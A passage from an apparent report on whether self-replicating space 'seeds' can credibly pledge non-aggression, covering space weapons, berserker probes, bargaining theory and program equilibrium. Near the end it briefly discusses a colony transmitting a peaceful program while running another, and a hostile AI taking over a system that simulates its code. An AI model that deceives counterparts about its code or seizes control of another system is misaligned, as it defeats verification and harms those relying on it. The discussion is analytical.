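The presence of unseen civilizations can also make striking the better choice. In a second example, a strong attacker, B, has already found V. When V strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak attacker, A, which attacks V before B does and probably fails. B has only one attack, and A's attack makes it more likely that V will already be gone when B's lands, so B uses its attack elsewhere. This differs from deterrence because B isn't afraid of V. On average, V exists at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, and 1.97 if it does nothing.

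Dam's result shows that an argument based only on the neighbour, whether for striking or for restraint, also needs an assumption about everyone else, so the result alone supports neither course. One objection is that the theorem allows very contrived beliefs, such as belief in an unseen protector that punishes exactly the course V was about to choose. A colony that expects strangers to behave the same way whatever it does can still conclude that striking the known aggressor is at least as good as doing nothing, even if the colony is almost certain that strangers will act. The disagreement is then about whether unseen civilizations are more likely to punish attackers or to prey on colonies that hold back, and nobody has observations to settle it.

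The model also starts after V has found its neighbour and measures only V's survival. The makers of a seed choose for all its copies at once, before they know whom any colony will meet. They may accept a pledge under which one colony loses 0.72 steps against a known aggressor if it prevents enough wars between colonies that were only afraid of each other. How often a colony would bear this loss depends partly on whether a first strike across interstellar distances is likely to work.

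## Whether attack or defence has the advantage across interstellar distances

A colony gives up very little by pledging never to attack if attacks nearly always fail or use more resources than they gain. Its neighbours can also believe the pledge more easily, because the colony had little reason to attack anyway. If a surprise attack can destroy a rival with few resources, the colony gives up more by making the pledge, and neighbours have more reason to doubt it. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) similarly argues that war on Earth is far more likely when conquest is easy.

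*Defence dominance* means that an attacker needs far more resources to take a defended territory than the defender needs to hold it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that space mostly favours defence in this way, and Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented the analysis in 2026. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and its neighbour Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each galaxy belongs to one civilization, which uses the energy of all its stars and has invented everything useful that physics allows, but nothing can travel faster than light. The attacker can use lasers, fast projectiles or invasion fleets, and Millidge argues that a well-prepared defender has the advantage against each.

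### Lasers

Such a civilization could surround its stars with solar collectors and use them to power lasers. A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the beam itself. Wiblin says that many stars firing together could put $10^{35}$ watts on a planet-sized target and destroy Earth in a few microseconds. The time is wrong by a factor of several hundred. Blowing Earth apart takes roughly $10^{32}$ joules, so the beam would need

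$$\frac{10^{32}\ \text{J}}{10^{35}\ \text{W}} = 10^{-3}\ \text{s}$$

or about a millisecond, which would make no difference to anyone on Earth.

The width of the beam matters more. Light spreads as it travels, and Kurzgesagt's *Sources*, the notes to a science channel's video on interstellar war, give the width of the spot it makes as

$$s = \frac{4}{\pi}\,\frac{\lambda D}{a}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $D$ the distance and $a$ the width of the mirror, or of many small lasers working as one. According to an unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, Millidge assumes mirrors about 1,000 kilometres wide and spots of a few hundred kilometres. Green light from a mirror that size would spread to about 15 million kilometres on the way from Andromeda. The critique puts the necessary width at $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ metres, which is hundreds or thousands of times the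 distance from Earth to the Sun. But its own formula gives about $5 \times 10^{10}$ metres, a third of that distance, and collectors around a single star could span that. The laser has to be far larger than Millidge assumed, but it is still a possible weapon.

Aiming the beam is harder. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the information used to aim it is 5 million years old when it hits. The attacker could still hit a star, because its motion is predictable over that time, but not a habitat that uses an engine to change course at random. Wiblin therefore advises defenders to pull the hydrogen out of their stars and share it among billions of such habitats.

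The attacker could widen the beam to cover everywhere a habitat might have gone, at the price of weakening it. If the habitat changes its speed by $u$, the information is $T$ old and the laser's power is $P$, the intensity is roughly

$$I = \frac{P}{\pi (uT)^2}$$

ignoring the pull of nearby stars. With $10^{35}$ watts and a change of 1 metre per second, the habitat would still face light about 900 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. With a change of 100 metres per second, it would face less than a tenth of sunlight. Dodging therefore works between galaxies, but a gentle drift is not enough.

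### Relativistic kill vehicles

A *relativistic kill vehicle* is a projectile that destroys its target by hitting it at a large fraction of the speed of light. Korhonen calculates that one tonne moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal. The projectile can carry sensors and small engines, so it can pick a target as it approaches and follow it if it dodges.

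However, the light from its launch arrives first. Over a distance $D$ the light takes $D/c$ and a projectile of speed $v$ takes $D/v$, so the defender's warning is at most

$$W = D\left(\frac{1}{v} - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

For a projectile from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light, this is about 278,000 years, which Wiblin rounds to 250,000.

| Distance at which the defender could first see it | Warning at 50% of light speed | At 90% | At 99% |
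|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,300 years |
| 10 light-years | 10 years | 13 months | 37 days |
| 1 light-hour, somewhat beyond Jupiter | 1 hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |

The defender gets this much warning only if it notices the projectile, which an attacker can keep cold and dark. Korhonen considers a starship like the British one on which Freitas based his design, heading for Earth at 12% of the speed of light. He estimates that a telescope as good as Hubble might spot it only 12 to 24 hours before it hit. He expects a purpose-built weapon to be harder to see.

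Faster projectiles are harder to hide. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) calculated how microwaves left over from the Big Bang would reflect off a fast object. If a mirror-like projectile came straight at an observer at 90% of the speed of light, the reflection would look like the glow of an object at about 52 kelvin, compared with less than 3 kelvin for the empty sky. At 99%, it would look like about 540 kelvin. A small projectile would still be very faint from far away, and a pointed nose would reflect much of the radiation away from the observer. Wiblin suggests that defenders could spread dust along the likely routes to slow projectiles and light them up.

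A defender who sees a projectile in time only has to push it off course, because space is so empty that the projectile will probably never hit anything else. But according to the critique, even a push can take a lot of energy. Its example seems to be a million-tonne projectile one light-hour away, travelling at 90% of the speed of light. The defender has about 4,000 seconds to move it 100 kilometres sideways with a laser, which the critique estimates would take about $10^{20}$ joules.

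The defender is actually worse off than this, because it sees the projectile an hour late. Only 400 seconds then remain, and a laser fired immediately reaches the projectile about 210 seconds before impact. To make the projectile miss, the laser must push it sideways at about 475 metres per second instead of 25, which takes about 19 times the energy. But the attacker used at least $10^{26}$ joules on the launch, so the defender still uses tens of thousands of times less energy.

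An attacker could send more projectiles than the defender can stop. Suppose the defences stop 99.9% of them and the attacker sends 1,000, the number in Kurzgesagt's scenario. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

For a civilization on one planet, one may be enough. Destroying a billion scattered habitats would take about a trillion projectiles.

### Invasion fleets

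An attacker who wants to take territory has to send ships that can stop. In the passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, Millidge argues that this is the weakest form of attack. The ships must carry fuel for braking, which the attacker must also accelerate at the start. While braking, they must point their exhaust at the defenders, which makes surprise difficult because braking could take thousands of years.

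The critique's reply is that a magnetic sail needs no fuel, because it brakes by dragging against the thin gas between galaxies. But by the critique's own account, the drag makes the sail glow, so the defender would probably see the fleet anyway.

The fleet would also arrive with old plans. Kurzgesagt imagines aliens 42 light-years away who send ships at a quarter of the speed of light. The trip takes 168 years, and their view of Earth is 42 years old when they leave. A fleet arriving in 2023 would have been prepared for the Earth of 1813, with its muskets and wooden warships. Earth could have had 126 years' warning, and its industry would be close by, while the fleet's nearest supplies would be 42 light-years away.

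Wiblin thinks invasion could matter only late in a war, after long bombardment. The attacker would do better to slip in a few self-replicating probes that build up industry unnoticed and then attack from close range. Defenders would have to find and destroy the probes early, which is one reason a seed pledged to non-aggression might still carry weapons.

A peaceful seed also has to brake in view of its neighbours, which may reassure them. Until it slows down, the people in its path can't tell it from a weapon. At half the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probe carries about 18 times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal.

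### Who is still in danger

Millidge's conclusion applies to mature civilizations that have prepared for war, but not to young ones or those that keep their people and industry in a few predictable places. Earth is an extreme case, since any attacker could calculate its orbit far in advance. Wiblin nevertheless thinks an attack in the next 1,000 years is very unlikely, because nobody has attacked in the past billion years.

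A newly landed seed is nearly as exposed. Suppose it lands ten light-years from a hostile neighbour and starts building Freitas's factory, which takes 500 years. The neighbour sees the landing ten years later and fires a projectile at 90% of the speed of light, which takes 11 years to arrive. The projectile could destroy the seed 21 years after it landed, with nearly all of the factory still to build. A defensive advantage would protect the colony only if it survived long enough to spread out.

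The other exception is an attacker that values destruction itself and does not mind losing more than it gains. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, a 2023 interview, Sandberg imagines one that is not cruel, a civilization that cares only about preventing suffering and wants to take resources away from a neighbour that causes it. Wiblin thinks an attacker with a concrete aim might achieve it with fewer resources by negotiating. He also expects a war on this scale to be visible across the universe and perhaps to draw in others, though Dam shows that the attacker could not know which side they would take.

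Civilizations that attack out of fear want to remove a threat, so it doesn't matter to them that the conquered galaxy would be worth less than the war. A low chance of success should still deter them. In Ou's model, a strike with a chance of success $q$ makes sense only when the risk of being attacked is above about $1-q$. Against a planet, $q$ might be 90%, so a 10% risk of being attacked would be enough to justify a strike. Against billions of moving habitats, $q$ might be 1% or lower, so even a very frightened civilization would wait unless it put the risk above about 99%.

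### Objections to defence dominance

According to the critique, the conclusion holds but the argument is circular, because it assumes two equally strong sides. Real opponents might differ enormously in strength. In the grabby-aliens model, every civilization ends up with many galaxies, so the largest could aim the output of many galaxies at a single one on its border. This could overwhelm even a defender that needs tens of thousands of times fewer resources per projectile. However, the attacker's more distant galaxies would take millions of years to join in, and the defender could also draw on its other galaxies.

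Defence may also require sacrifices beyond the energy spent on shooting back. Collectors around a star are probably the most efficient way to use its light, but they can't dodge. A civilization that breaks up its stars and scatters its people for safety loses energy and communicates more slowly, even if no one ever attacks. A believed pledge would therefore be valuable even if conquest were never worthwhile, because neighbours who trusted it could keep their efficient structures, though they would be taking a serious risk if the pledge were false.

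Hiding may not work as well as Millidge hopes. He suggests sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, but according to the critique, its gravity would bend passing laser light inward and could focus it on them. Another objection in the critique is that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. The heat is less of a problem for the defender, because an observer in Andromeda would see only where the habitats were 2.5 million years ago.

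The analysis also assumes no major surprises in physics. Faster-than-light travel would let an attacker strike with fresh information and no warning, although it might help the defender just as much. A less speculative danger is vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state and the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light. Nobody could avoid or deflect it, and it would leave nothing to conquer, so defence dominance could hold even if one reckless civilization could destroy its neighbours. Sandberg notes that even vacuum decay would not reach everyone, because the expansion of the universe carries the most distant regions away too fast.

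Models of conflict on Earth give some support to the idea that defence improves as civilizations grow. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. If war in space follows the same pattern, new colonies would be in the early stage, when more investment helps attackers more than defenders. But neither model covers beams or projectiles that cross light-years.

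### Neighbouring stars

The first colonies to meet will probably be sister colonies a few light-years apart, and at that distance the defender loses much of its advantage. Sandberg thinks the likelihood of war depends on scale. Everything in Earth orbit is dangerously close together, while people spread further out are hard to hit. But as interstellar travel improves, whole solar systems may become easy to reach.

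At ten light-years, the information used to aim a laser is 20 years old when the beam arrives, compared with 5 million years between galaxies. If an attacker used the full output of a star like the Sun and spread the beam over everywhere a habitat could have gone after changing its speed by 100 metres per second, the habitat would receive about 22 times the sunlight that Earth does. Between galaxies, the same change in speed reduced this to less than a tenth of Earth's sunlight. To be as safe at ten light-years, the habitat would have to change its speed by about 1.5 kilometres per second. Planets could not avoid the beam. In Kurzgesagt's scenario, aliens 42 light-years away focus 1% of a small star's output on Earth, and the exposed side receives nearly 3 million times normal sunlight.

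Projectiles would also give much less warning. Kurzgesagt imagines 300-kilogram missiles that travel at 99.9999996% of the speed of light. By the warning formula, light emitted after they reached full speed would arrive only 5.3 seconds before they did. But they have to accelerate first, and the defender can see their engines. With a steady acceleration $g$, as felt on board, the first light of the launch leads the missile by about

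$$\frac{c}{g}$$

however far away the target is. This is nearly a year at the acceleration of gravity on Earth, and about three and a half days at 100 times that.

Each missile would need about 590,000 tonnes of fuel, half of it antimatter. Kurzgesagt says the aliens in its scenario could make enough antimatter for 1,000 missiles in 102.5 days, but that figure is for one-kilogram missiles. Making enough for 300-kilogram missiles would take them about 84 years. Slower projectiles would need far less fuel and would still give only months of warning.

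So neither side clearly has the advantage at this range, which may be the worst situation for both. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When offence has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. They do worst in between, where they need many weapons to deter attacks and any war is large. If neighbouring colonies are in this middle range, believable pledges could free most of the resources they would otherwise put into weapons. But a colony that disarmed because of a false pledge would have only years or months to correct its mistake.

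### Do first settlers keep what they take?

Wiblin concludes that the universe will probably become a stable patchwork, in which whoever settles a galaxy first is likely to keep it. Even an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would make more by using its own galaxy than by invading the next one. Wiblin expects ownership to be almost entirely decided during a settlement phase of a few million years.

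If this is right, a seed gives up almost nothing by pledging not to invade mature galaxies, since it would usually leave them alone anyway. A non-aggression pledge would matter mainly during settlement, before a galaxy is mature. At half the speed of light, seeds need about 200,000 years to cross the Milky Way, even without stopping to copy themselves. If a rival lands on the far side in that time, the two will meet as young colonies around neighbouring stars, where distance protects them much less than it protects whole galaxies.

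Defence dominance would also intensify the race for empty galaxies, because whoever arrived first could keep what they claimed. A ban on attacks would not slow this race.

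## Keeping weapons to defend against hostile replicators

Defence has the advantage across interstellar distances only when the defender has prepared for war. A colony that carried no weapons because it had pledged non-aggression would lose most of the safety that distance offers. It would also be helpless against a machine that ignores treaties and has no home that the colony could threaten in return.

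### Berserkers

Such machines are called berserkers, after the ones in stories Fred Saberhagen began publishing in 1963. His berserkers are self-replicating weapons left over from a war between two alien species, and they still try to destroy all life. In *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), the scientist and novelist David Brin took the idea seriously as an explanation for why nobody has heard from aliens. He gave weight to explanations that don't require every civilization to behave alike. Deadly probes meet that criterion, because if even one civilization in 10,000 were xenophobic enough to build them, they could destroy all the others soon after each discovered radio. Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) quotes his conclusion that only this hypothesis and an "ecological holocaust" fit both the observations and that criterion, and that both are "depressing to consider".

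Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes how berserkers could arise by accident, as harmless scouts copy their programs with small errors for aeons until some of their descendants become destructive.

### Probes that eat probes

Errors could also produce probes that hunt other probes, since another probe is a ready supply of refined parts. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested whether such predators could have thinned out the galaxy's probes enough to explain why we see none. He simulated 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre, linked them into a network, and let both kinds of probe spread along the links. At each star, their numbers follow the equations that biologists use for foxes and rabbits:

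$$\frac{dR}{dt} = aR\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right) - kRP \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = eRP - mP$$

Here $R$ is the number of prey probes, $P$ the number of predators and $K$ the number of prey the star can support. The prey multiply at rate $a$ and lose probes to predators at rate $k$. The predators multiply at rate $e$ by eating prey and break down at rate $m$. The full model also includes probes that arrive from other stars or leave for them.

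At a single star, both populations rise and fall over about 9 million years, then settle. With Forgan's values, a star that could support 20,000 prey ends up with 1,000 prey and about 430 predators, because the predators run short of food after removing 95% of the prey. The whole network behaves similarly, although it can take 200 to 400 million years to settle if few probes travel between stars. If the prey multiply faster at some stars than at others, the totals never settle. Many prey survive in every version of the model, so Forgan concludes that predators do not explain why we see no alien probes.

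Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that predatory probes, unlike foxes that depend on rabbits, can survive without prey by mining asteroids. In their model, the original probes die out once predators can also grow on raw materials. The prey population falls whenever there are more than about $a/k$ predators, and predators that can live on raw materials eventually exceed that number. The mutant predators then spread through the galaxy as fast as the original probes would have.

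A peaceful seed has a reason to carry weapons, because they would lower $k$, the rate at which predators kill, and so raise the number of predators the originals could withstand. If raw materials ran short before the predators reached that number, the originals would survive.

Chen and colleagues also advise against programming probes to stop gathering material when they no longer recognize their relatives. They worry that linking gathering to recognition could produce predators that eat only the original probes, which would slow the spread. But they count it as a success if mutants replace the originals and keep expanding. Makers who care more about peace than expansion might prefer the slower spread.

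Other models make predators look less dangerous. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that predators start behind the expanding front and also have to stop to copy themselves, so they can't overtake it in every direction. This doesn't protect the colonies behind the front. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that copying errors pile up until the probes break down, so no civilization's probes get far. Ellery replies that probes keep spreading as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail.

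### What Earth's survival shows

The predators in those models prey on machines, so the models don't show how likely it is that there are berserkers, which hunt civilizations. The best evidence against berserkers is that Earth is still here, but the strength of that evidence depends on what would provoke them to attack.

Oxygen and forests have made Earth's life visible from far away for hundreds of millions of years. Suppose there was a 50% chance that berserkers which sterilize every living planet they find had spread through the galaxy, and a 1% chance that they would have missed Earth if they had. Our survival then lowers the chance that they exist to about 1%. The main weakness of this argument is that only observers on a planet that escaped sterilization could make it.

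Brin's berserkers wait for radio signals, which humans have been broadcasting for only about a century. A berserker that set out at a tenth of the speed of light on detecting the first broadcasts could have arrived by now only from within about nine light-years. Humanity's survival so far is therefore almost no evidence against berserkers listening from further away. Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) allows that berserkers might not yet consider humanity advanced, but presents their absence nearby as more likely.

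There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. The physicist Adrian Kent suggested in 2005 that aliens are common but hide from predators. In *On Berserkers*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that Kent never showed how such a universe could stay in balance. Kent himself notes that some stronger power must have stopped any predator that tried to dominate, and that it is unclear why that power did not then dominate instead. Hanson also thinks an inhabited planet is worth little more than an empty one, so predators would attack the inhabitants mainly to remove competitors.

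Berserkers near Earth therefore look unlikely. But seeds would settle millions of systems over billions of years, so some could meet berserkers even if the risk at each star were tiny.

### Lasers that defend and destroy

Even if berserkers are rare, a colony that arms against them worries its neighbours. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the same problem between states, where many of the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Two conditions determine how serious this *security dilemma* is.

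| | Others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones | Others cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | The safest case, since states can arm without alarming anyone | Arming causes alarm, but modest forces are enough |
| **Attack has the advantage** | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may pay | The most dangerous case |

Well-prepared galaxies probably belong in the top row, and neighbouring stars somewhere between the two rows. Lasers are the main defence against projectiles, so whether colonies can reach the left-hand column depends largely on them.

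Consider again the million-tonne projectile that a defender first sees one light-hour away, coming at 90% of the speed of light. A rock of that mass is nearly 100 metres wide. To focus green light on it at that distance, the defender needs a mirror about 7 kilometres wide, and to push it aside in time, roughly $10^{19}$ watts. If the defender points the same laser at a planet ten light-years away, the beam spreads to about 8,800 kilometres, which is still narrower than Earth. The light on the planet is then

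$$\frac{10^{19}\ \text{W}}{\pi\,(4.4\times10^{6}\ \text{m})^2} \approx 1.6\times10^{5}\ \text{W/m}^2$$

or about 120 times normal sunlight. Any laser that can protect a colony from such a projectile can also burn the planet next door.

Building the laser for a shorter range does not make the distant planet safer. At half the range, the mirror can be half as wide, which spreads the light at the planet over four times the area. But the defender also has half the time, so it has to push the projectile sideways twice as fast. That takes twice the energy in half the time, or four times the power, so the light is just as intense when it reaches the planet.

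Small lasers on outposts one light-hour from the colony would help more. Each would push aside only projectiles that passed within 36 light-seconds, which would then have over an hour to drift off target. A 70-metre mirror would be enough, and at the same power one outpost could add only about 1% to a distant planet's sunlight. But covering every direction would take about 40,000 outposts, and together they could do more damage than the single large laser. The neighbours would be safe only if the outposts shared a power supply that could run just a few of them at a time.

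A laser that pushes probes has a less dangerous beam than the defensive laser. Accelerating Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probe to half the speed of light at 1 g takes at most about $1.5\times10^{14}$ watts, some 65,000 times less than the defensive laser needs. The threat comes from the probe, which is a relativistic kill vehicle if it never brakes. The novelist Charles Stross, quoted on Overcoming Bias, similarly points out that today's chemical rockets are formidable weapons even without nuclear warheads.

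### Designs that might reassure a neighbour

Some defences threaten other colonies much less than lasers do.

| Design | What it does for the colony | What a neighbour may still fear |
|---|---|---|
| Small lasers on outposts | Push projectiles aside early | All of them firing together |
| Local sensors | Give warning of projectiles and replicators | Little, unless the colony adds telescopes that can pick out distant targets |
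| Dispersal | Leaves no single target worth hitting | A colony that no longer fears retaliation |
| Armour | Protects against debris and weak beams | The same |
| Limits on launches | Give no protection | Projectiles launched years apart that arrive together |

Dispersal and armour harm nobody, but they make it safer for a colony to start a war, because its victims can't hit back effectively. They reassure neighbours only if the colony also lacks the means to attack. Armour also does little to protect anything that can't move. A shield that could withstand a sustained beam from a whole galaxy might take more material than several stars contain.

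A limit on launches addresses the means of attack, but it has to be strict. Over ten light-years, a projectile takes 20 years at half the speed of light and about 11 years at 90%. A colony could launch slower projectiles first and faster ones last, so that nearly nine years of launches arrived at once. That would be about nine projectiles at one launch a year, but more than 3,000 at one a day, and defences that stop 99.9% of them would probably let some through. A strict limit would also prevent the colony from using its launcher for rapid settlement, which many makers would regard as the whole purpose of a seed.

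### When a pledged colony may shoot

This report defines a colony as whatever machinery a seed builds, so a berserker's factory also counts as a colony. A pledge never to attack other colonies, read literally, would protect the berserker. The pledge therefore needs a clause that lets a colony destroy hostile machines in its own system, and the makers then have to consider how much further self-defence may go. The clauses below are based on general reasoning about self-defence.

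Shooting at objects in flight is the easiest use of weapons to allow, if the makers choose the right test. A fast-moving object may be a weapon or a ship full of settlers, and pushing settlers off course could kill them. But settlers have to brake before they arrive. A ship moving at half the speed of light and braking at Earth gravity (1 g) must start about 0.15 light-years out, or roughly 1,300 light-hours. If it is still at full speed one light-hour away, it would have to brake about 1,300 times as hard to stop. A clause that allows a colony to deflect such an object would rarely harm settlers, and neighbours would know how to approach safely. The clause would not cover an invasion fleet, which brakes just as settlers do. If it were extended to braking ships, all peaceful travellers would know that the colony may shoot them on suspicion.

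Retaliation after a strike is harder to fit into a pledge of peace. It may deter a neighbour that has something to lose, as Korhonen's argument suggests, but it would not deter a berserker whose makers died long ago. Wiblin advises defenders to keep a powerful counterattack force that enemies cannot see. Hiding weapons would worsen the main problem with a no-first-use pledge, because even a colony that seemed unarmed could no longer reassure its neighbours. A colony's makers could limit mistaken retaliation by allowing it to fire only at the launchers used in the attack. But the shots would arrive decades later, when the launchers might belong to someone else or have homes built around them.

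A colony might also want to clear replicators from a neighbour's territory before they spread. If the replicators multiply slowly enough, the colony could wait for the neighbour to ask for help, or ask for permission to act. Across ten light-years, a request and its answer take 20 years. Replicators that double every 500 years, the time Freitas's factory takes to grow, would increase by only 3% in that time. If they doubled every year, they would increase about a millionfold, and the neighbour might be dead before it could answer. An exception for such emergencies would be as open to abuse and honest mistakes as the exception for rescue, because any growing colony is a mass of self-replicating machinery. Neighbours could then rely on the pledge only as long as the colony kept recognizing them as a civilization.

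Acting first on strong evidence sounds more cautious than it is. Suppose one neighbour in 1,000 prepares an attack in any given century. A colony's warning system catches 99% of these preparations, and raises a false alarm about 1% of innocent neighbours. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.99}{0.001 \times 0.99 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

so ten out of eleven pre-emptive strikes would hit a neighbour that had planned nothing. If false alarms in different centuries are independent, an innocent neighbour would face a 40% chance of being struck within about 5,000 years. In the earlier Hobbesian-trap example, a 40% risk was the level above which striking first became the better choice. A pledge with this clause could therefore bring about the attack that it was supposed to prevent. It would also give peaceful neighbours a reason to hide anything that might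 look like preparation for war, which would make the colony's evidence even less reliable.

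## Why a civilization that cannot inspect the code might or might not believe the pledge

A colony that cannot tell what its neighbour intends may fire on a false alarm, and the same ignorance makes the neighbour's pledge of non-aggression hard to believe. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the best-known account of how such ignorance leads to war. War wastes resources, so two rational states should both prefer to agree in advance on roughly the division a war would produce. Fearon found two convincing reasons why they might fail to agree. Each side knows things about its own strength and aims that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. A side may also be unable to bind itself to a deal it will later want to break. Fearon wrote about states on Earth, so applying his theory to seeds is an extension.

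### Lies and broken deals

In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect on the Germans, because Russia would have had reason to say the same thing if it were bluffing. Fearon uses a simple model to show why a rival learns nothing from announcements that anyone can make without giving anything up. If the rival responded more favorably to one announcement than to the others, everyone would make that one, whatever they intended. A colony that radios its pledge has the same problem, because a colony that planned to attack would have reason to send the same message.

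Openness can be dangerous too. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's forces were much better than Russia believed, and Russia might have compromised if it had known. But Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. A peaceful colony that showed its neighbour every weapon to prove they were all defensive would also show the neighbour how to defeat it.

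Fearon illustrates the problem of broken deals with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Repeated dealings do not help, because a dead gunslinger cannot punish anyone in the next round. The frequent contact that supports peace in Ou's model would therefore work only if the victim of a first strike could still respond. In Fearon's model, no deal holds without enforcement when

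$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B$$

where $p_f$ and $p_s$ are one side's chances of winning if it strikes first or second, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two sides' costs of war as shares of what they are fighting over. If striking first raises a colony's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, peace is possible only if the war would cost the two sides more than 40% of the prize between them. Mature galaxies gain little from surprise, so modest costs would be enough to keep the peace between them. Young colonies around neighbouring stars might gain a lot.

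A seed is also a rising power. Suppose a newly landed seed would have a 5% chance of winning a war against its neighbour now, and a 50% chance in every later period. In each period the seed takes some share of the disputed resources, and the neighbour either accepts this or goes to war. The neighbour does best to attack at once if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the seed's chances now and later, and $\delta$ is how much each period counts compared with the one before. The cost $c_B$ is now a multiple of what all the disputed resources are worth in one period. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the resources are worth ten periods in total. Even if war would cost the neighbour half of that, the left side is 0.40 and the right side only 0.05, so it attacks.

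The seed in this model never fires first. It takes more as it grows and leaves the neighbour to accept this or fight. A pledge that forbids only destruction would therefore not reduce the neighbour's reason to attack a young seed. A pledge that also forbids taking what others hold would help more, if the neighbour believed it.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects both of Fearon's problems to be worse with AI, because an AI's strength is hard to measure and can jump suddenly, and its aims are hard to read from its internal workings. He considers AIs about as powerful as humanity and leaves out far stronger ones, which would have so little to lose from fighting that bargaining wouldn't matter. For the same reason, his argument doesn't cover an ancient civilization that meets a seed on its first asteroid.

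### What reading each other's code would achieve

If two colonies could inspect each other's code, a pledge could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's code before acting. If both players submit the same program, one that keeps the peace with an identical program and attacks any other, each gets 3 under the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches to a different program is attacked and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, which makes the pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

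The comparison is fragile, because two peaceful programs that differ by a single character would attack each other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, a paper in the field they call open-source game theory, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a more flexible program. This program attacks unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other side will keep the peace. When two copies meet, each seems to be waiting for the other.

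Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that the two programs do not get stuck. According to the theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs keep the peace. If it had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and keep the peace, so the statement would be true. The theorem then implies that the proof exists, and both programs keep the peace as long as they are allowed to search for long enough proofs.

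Giving the benefit of the doubt works less well. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a match between a suspicious program, which attacks unless it can prove that the other side will keep the peace, and a trusting one, which keeps the peace unless it can prove that the other side will attack. Swapping "attack" and "keep the peace" everywhere turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. The suspicious program can't be the one that keeps the peace, because it does so only with proof that the other side will too. It therefore attacks, while the trusting program keeps the peace.

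### What a transmitted copy of the code proves

These results hold only if the program each side reads is the one that will act. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this, and Critch and colleagues assume that each side fully sees the other's true operating procedures. Colonies ten light-years apart would have neither a shared computer nor a full view of each other's procedures.

A colony could send its neighbour a peaceful program and run a different one. A digital signature would show who sent the program and that nobody altered it on the way, but not which program the sender is running. Some processors on Earth can sign a report of the software they are running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. But a fully self-replicating seed makes its own computers, so the sender would also be the manufacturer that the neighbour has to trust.

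Proof of what one computer runs would also not show what the others run. Suppose a civilization has 300 colonies and each has an independent 1% chance of running something other than the pledge. The chance that at least one does is 95%. If three do, even a neighbour who could inspect ten colonies at random would miss all three about 90% of the time.

The neighbour would also have to understand what it received. If the seed's AI is as hard to interpret as Goldstein describes, the neighbour may not be able to tell how it would behave, even with the complete program. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, has programs simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. But simulating a stranger's program means running it, and Hippke and Learned warn that this could let a hostile AI take over. If the pledge banned sending code to strangers to prevent such attacks, a peaceful colony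 could not offer its own code as evidence.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game without any code. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack. In a stag hunt, both peace and war remain possible, but sending the code does not make peace any more secure.

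Partial information still helps if it reveals anything about how the other side will act. In simulations with eight programs, more transparency generally increased both how much cooperation could last and how much populations of programs settled on. A neighbour therefore needs evidence that would be hard for a hostile civilization to produce.

### How far to believe a broadcast

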